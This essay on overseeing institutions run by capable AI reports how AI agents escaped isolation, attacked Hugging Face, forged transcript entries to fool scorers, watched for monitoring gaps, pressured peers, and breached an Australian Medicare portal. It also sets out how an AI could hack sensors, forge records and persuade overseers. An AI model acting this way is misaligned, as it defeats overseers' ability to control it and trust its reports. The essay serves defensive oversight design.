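Some technical proposals would combine verification and enforcement. Baker and colleagues describe AI chips that block forbidden uses, so the same mechanism proves compliance and enforces it. This would be quick and hard to evade, but whoever controlled the list of permitted software could switch off a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

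Requiring several parties to approve an action can also protect a violator, as Iran's allies on the Security Council have shown. Overseers could reduce this problem by requiring more approvals for actions that would do more harm if mistaken. For example, any one of five observers could demand an explanation, any two could demand an inspection, and any four could ground the institution's drones.

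## What changes when the watched institution is run by capable AI?

Soviet whalers and Volkswagen's engineers deceived their overseers with ordinary human skill. An institution run by capable AI would have far more skilled labour available for deception, working day and night at low cost. This would weaken some kinds of outside checks much more than others.

### Breaking into sensors

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest hacking test. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. No model had beaten AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly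 defended network until April.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). States have hacked one another for decades, but they needed scarce specialists. At that price, an institution could make a thousand attempts on its overseers' systems for $168,000.

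The test doesn't show that these models could defeat a well-defended monitoring system. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas real defenders might notice an intruder within 15 hours. But an institution could spend much more than AISI did, and the safeguards on public models might not apply to its own models.

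Other tests support this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries. Such systems run physical equipment, so they probably resemble a sensor network more than an office network does.

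The overseers' offices may be the easiest target. A camera that only sends signed pictures gives an attacker little to exploit, but the analysts who store and study those pictures probably use a network much like the one AISI tested. The watched institution could alter the results after they arrived, without touching a camera.

### Forging records and choosing the moment

In July 2026, OpenAI was using hacking exercises to test tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that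 the agents that attacked were mainly trying to learn how their exercises were scored.

Many of the exercises were impossible, so the agents looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. They believed an automated scorer would read the transcript of their actions. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. These entries were small tests and were obvious once found. The true share is probably higher, since METR knows its search missed some cases and a better forgery would be harder to spot.

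By 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, the agents had found no way to change entries the system had already recorded. This is a good reason to send records to outsiders immediately. An institution that wants to deceive outsiders then has to prepare the lie before the event, when it may not know what other evidence will exist.

Forging evidence about a whole depot would be harder than forging a command, because the pictures would have to match the weather, the fuel deliveries and anything outsiders had photographed. Whale scientists distrusted Soviet data partly because the figures didn't fit everyone else's. But an AI institution could generate thousands of pictures and logs and check them against one another before releasing them, so overseers should expect fewer inconsistencies within its records. They would do better to compare those records with evidence the institution has never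 seen, such as photographs they haven't published.

The agents also studied gaps in their own records. Their computers occasionally reset, which wiped recent activity from the transcripts. Agents built automatic monitors to alert one another to resets, and some tried to trigger one, though METR found no sign that they succeeded. An institution could similarly learn when a satellite passes, when a camera goes down for repair and which depots inspectors tend to visit.

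People are bad at choosing at random, and a capable AI could probably find patterns in their choices, but no AI can predict a fair die. Overseers could therefore roll dice to choose which depot to inspect. They could wait to roll until they are in the car, so that the institution can't learn their destination from their travel bookings.

### Persuading the observers

An institution that can't alter the evidence may still mislead its overseers about what it means. Iranian and Soviet officials did this by offering innocent explanations for what inspectors or satellites had found. An AI institution could tailor its argument to each overseer, based on everything that person had written, and prepare an answer to every objection.

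The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence about persuasion among AI agents. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. Agents acting as recruiters also pressed others to take part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises.

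Human inspectors may or may not be much harder to persuade. Either way, it would help to have one group collect the evidence and another hear the institution's explanation. An inspector who counts 530 drones at the depots should report 530 before anyone from the institution explains why 30 of them should be excluded. Agreeing in advance on a count that automatically triggers an inquiry would also leave less to argue about.

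### How outsiders learned of AI misconduct in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
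| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the Australian agency notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The data was not very sensitive, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. But Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach themselves, and the government set up an inquiry into why. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials in late September. Even then, the prime minister gave the date of the breach as 18 July, a month later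 than the date in the documents.

The breach partly supports the case for self-reporting, because OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of agent runs and disclosed it when nobody else had noticed. But OpenAI also decided when to tell Australia and supplied most of the explanation. A security institution might need only a few days to do something irreversible, so a truthful report after 83 days could come too late.

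In September, OpenAI said it was introducing a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which AI models acted without authorization or evaded oversight, ABC News reported. But a company can disclose only the cases it notices, and it would notice fewer if agents managed to weaken its monitoring.

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company later asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate.

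### Who supplied METR's data?

OpenAI supplied both of METR's main sources, the messages the agents had exchanged and the transcripts of what they had done. METR could ask for more, and got it, but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. The investigation therefore depended on OpenAI at almost every step between the events and the findings:

| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Recording | OpenAI's systems, which some agents had tampered with |
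| Holding the records | OpenAI |
| Choosing what to hand over | OpenAI, partly in response to METR's requests |
| Interpretation | METR and Redwood, relying heavily on an OpenAI model |
| Publication | METR, after OpenAI had removed some non-public information |

OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. It had disclosed that agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and that they compromised more of its systems after 13 July, but both were outside METR's remit.

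The chain of custody also had a gap. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

METR did check whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, which the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This was a good test, because a missing agent's messages would have no matching transcript. But OpenAI had also supplied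 the messages, so the test couldn't reveal an agent missing from both sets.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It said that not wanting to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, but not its main conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat faced a much cruder version of this pressure, because their clients could replace them.

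*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, because the investigators read original transcripts, published findings that embarrassed the company and were open about their restrictions. OpenAI could still redact the report and refuse access next time, which led one commenter in the LessWrong discussion to argue, fairly, that nobody should call it independent. The report provides a good deal of evidence about the attack during the dates the investigators were allowed to examine, but very little about what happened outside them.

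The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants more access for future investigations, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of training data, and the ability to run every model involved. At OpenAI, METR could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because the company had blocked access to it.

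### When people need AI to read the evidence

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each had been only a million tokens, 1,300 of them would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person about 32 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

METR therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which people struggled to check.

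The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved it.

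METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Overseers of an AI institution would have the same difficulty with footage from thousands of cameras. Even if they owned all the sensors and held all the data, they might still depend on an AI model to interpret it.

### Three remedies compared

Overseers could use measurements that people can read unaided, have AI from several makers analyse the data, or use instruments that nobody can reach over a network. Each deals with a different weakness.

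| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements that people can read | Mistaken or dishonest AI analysts | Rare violations among too much data |
| AI from independent makers | Errors and loyalties peculiar to one model | Errors that the models share |
| One-way or offline instruments | Hacking through the network | Tampering by hand, staged scenes and late discovery |

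People can detect routine cheating by checking random samples. Suppose an institution's drones make 100,000 flights a day and 100 of those flights break a rule. Twenty people who each watch 200 randomly chosen recordings would cover 4% of the flights. If they recognise any violation they see, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). But if only one flight breaks the rule, their chance of finding it is 4%, so finding a single crucial flight would take AI or luck.

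Using models from several makers would at least avoid having a model investigate its own copies. Commenters on LessWrong wondered why METR hadn't used Anthropic's models or ones that anyone can download. But models from different makers may still make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text. They might also share the tendency to take another AI's point of view.

Overseers could measure how often two models miss the same violations by planting 200 known violations in the data. If each model misses 20 and their errors are independent, both should miss the same violation only about twice. If both miss the same 12, the second model catches only 8 of the first model's 20 misses, rather than about 18. The models might still behave differently with real violations, especially if they can tell which ones are planted.

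A one-way link carries data out of a sensor but has no hardware to carry anything back, so nobody can use it to send the sensor commands. An offline recorder has no link at all, so inspectors collect its recordings by hand. Either would defeat the kind of attack that AISI tested, at least at the sensor. But the overseers would have to visit to repair or update the instrument, and with an offline recorder they might learn of a violation weeks late. The isolation also has to be physical. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another mainly in software, and they got around that by using a service they all shared.

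To check a limit on drones, overseers could have cameras send pictures over one-way links, people count the drones in a random sample of the pictures, and models from two makers search the rest. But people could read only a tiny share of the messages leaving a data centre, and many of those might mean little to them, so overseers would depend mostly on AI analysts.

### Are six layers really six?

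Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself. They had in mind states and companies with large workforces, so some of the layers would work differently for an institution with few people.

| Layer | How it would work | Problem with an AI institution |
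|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run | The institution might find flaws before the overseers do |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | Overseers need trusted computers to analyse it |
| Analogue sensors | Devices measure physical quantities such as power | Overseers need trusted computers here too |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | There may be few staff |
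| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | An AI system's answers are another self-report |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | There are fewer people to recruit as sources |

According to Baker and colleagues, the three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, while the other three could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. An institution run by AI would therefore weaken the first three and leave its overseers relying on the other three. Two of those might also share trusted computers, so a flaw in the computers could disable both.

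*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) raises a deeper objection. It considers a superintelligent system with limited authority over a task such as checking compliance with a treaty. Existing methods of control rely on overseers being able to roughly follow what the body they oversee is doing. One check can then be weak while the others hold. A central bank, for example, may explain itself badly but still have to answer to legislators who can see whether inflation is on target and can replace its leaders.

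Rost argues that these checks weaken together if the system far outthinks its overseers. Openness, questioning and penalties all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. The system could also anticipate the measures they use and influence the results.

Suppose that three checks each miss 20% of violations. If they are independent, all three miss the same violation 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If a shared weakness also disables all three at once 5% of the time, the chance of missing a violation rises to about 5.8% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008), which is about seven times as high.

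| Number of checks | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance with a 5% common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

Doubling the number of checks from three to six barely helps, because the common cause disables the new checks too. Adding one check that doesn't share the weakness helps more, even if it is mediocre. For example, if overseers add a count by human inspectors that misses half of all violations, but for unrelated reasons, the chance of missing a violation falls from 5.8% to 2.9%.

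After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly concluded, among other things, that security controls must be independent of one another. If several of the overseers' checks fail together, the cause will most likely be a shared AI analyst, a shared supplier, or the overseers themselves. If the institution persuades the overseers that a reading is harmless, the number of sensors that produced it no longer matters.

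Baker and colleagues and Rost mostly describe different steps. The six layers are separate ways of collecting evidence, while Rost is concerned with what happens when somebody has to judge it. Both can be right, in which case a system with six good sources of evidence would still have one weak point, the step where somebody judges that evidence.

That point is weaker for some limits than for others. People can see that an institution has 530 drones when it is allowed only 500, even if they can't follow its reasoning. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results, and clear limits on physical objects come close to this. The argument is stronger for an institution's explanations of ambiguous evidence and for what it does inside its computers. Rost also considers only a single system and suggests that several could check one another, though they might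 collude.

The argument is about systems far more capable than those of 2026, and it rests on political theory rather than experiments. METR struggled mainly because there was too much to read. The transcripts were hard to interpret, but a person with enough time could probably have understood most of them, and METR thought a reasonable human researcher would have made fewer errors than its AI analysts. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is inaccessible because people lack the tools from reasoning that no human could follow, which would remain inaccessible even with better tools.

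### What stays hard to fake

Some physical facts constrain any institution, however intelligent:

- **Energy:** Computing takes electricity, and nearly all of it becomes heat that has to go somewhere.
- **Position:** A drone can't be at two depots at once, so if every depot rolls out its drones at the same moment, the institution can't move them between counts.
- **Distance:** No signal travels faster than light. If a device answers an unpredictable question within a thousandth of a second, it is at most 150 km away.
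- **Radioactive decay:** Nobody can speed up or slow down the build-up of americium that exposed North Korea's false declaration.

An institution could still get around the conclusions that overseers draw from these facts. It could design chips that do more work with the same electricity, so a power reading would show how much energy it used but not how much computing it did. It could put the device that responds to a location check in the right building and the rest of the computer elsewhere. It might also find better ways to hide heat or disguise a drone. But it can't run the chips without power, so overseers should prefer limits stated in physical terms, such as megawatts and buildings, where they can.

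The facts also help only if the institution can't change the readings. It could make a wattmeter connected to its network show any number, so overseers would need to measure the power on a line outside the fence, with an instrument they brought themselves.

Digital signatures and hashes offer weaker protection than physics. They work because nobody knows a practical way to solve certain mathematical problems, and a sufficiently capable AI might find one. Overseers who rely on them should also keep full copies of the most important records where the institution can't reach them.

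### What no outside sensor would cover

Outside sensors can't detect an extra copy of the institution's AI stored on a disk until somebody runs it, which could be years later.

When the institution misuses information it holds lawfully, it leaves even less to observe. Suppose it is allowed to read messages to look for weapons smugglers, and some of the messages mention a legislator's illness. If it later uses that knowledge to choose the right week for a difficult request, it has not collected any new information or sent anything unusual.

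Founders would have to remove the opportunity to break limits like these instead of watching for violations. Another body could hold the messages and release only those that match a court order. It could also hold the AI's weights and run the computers, so the institution never had a copy of the AI to give away. Both arrangements would give that body a great deal of power, so it would need overseers too.
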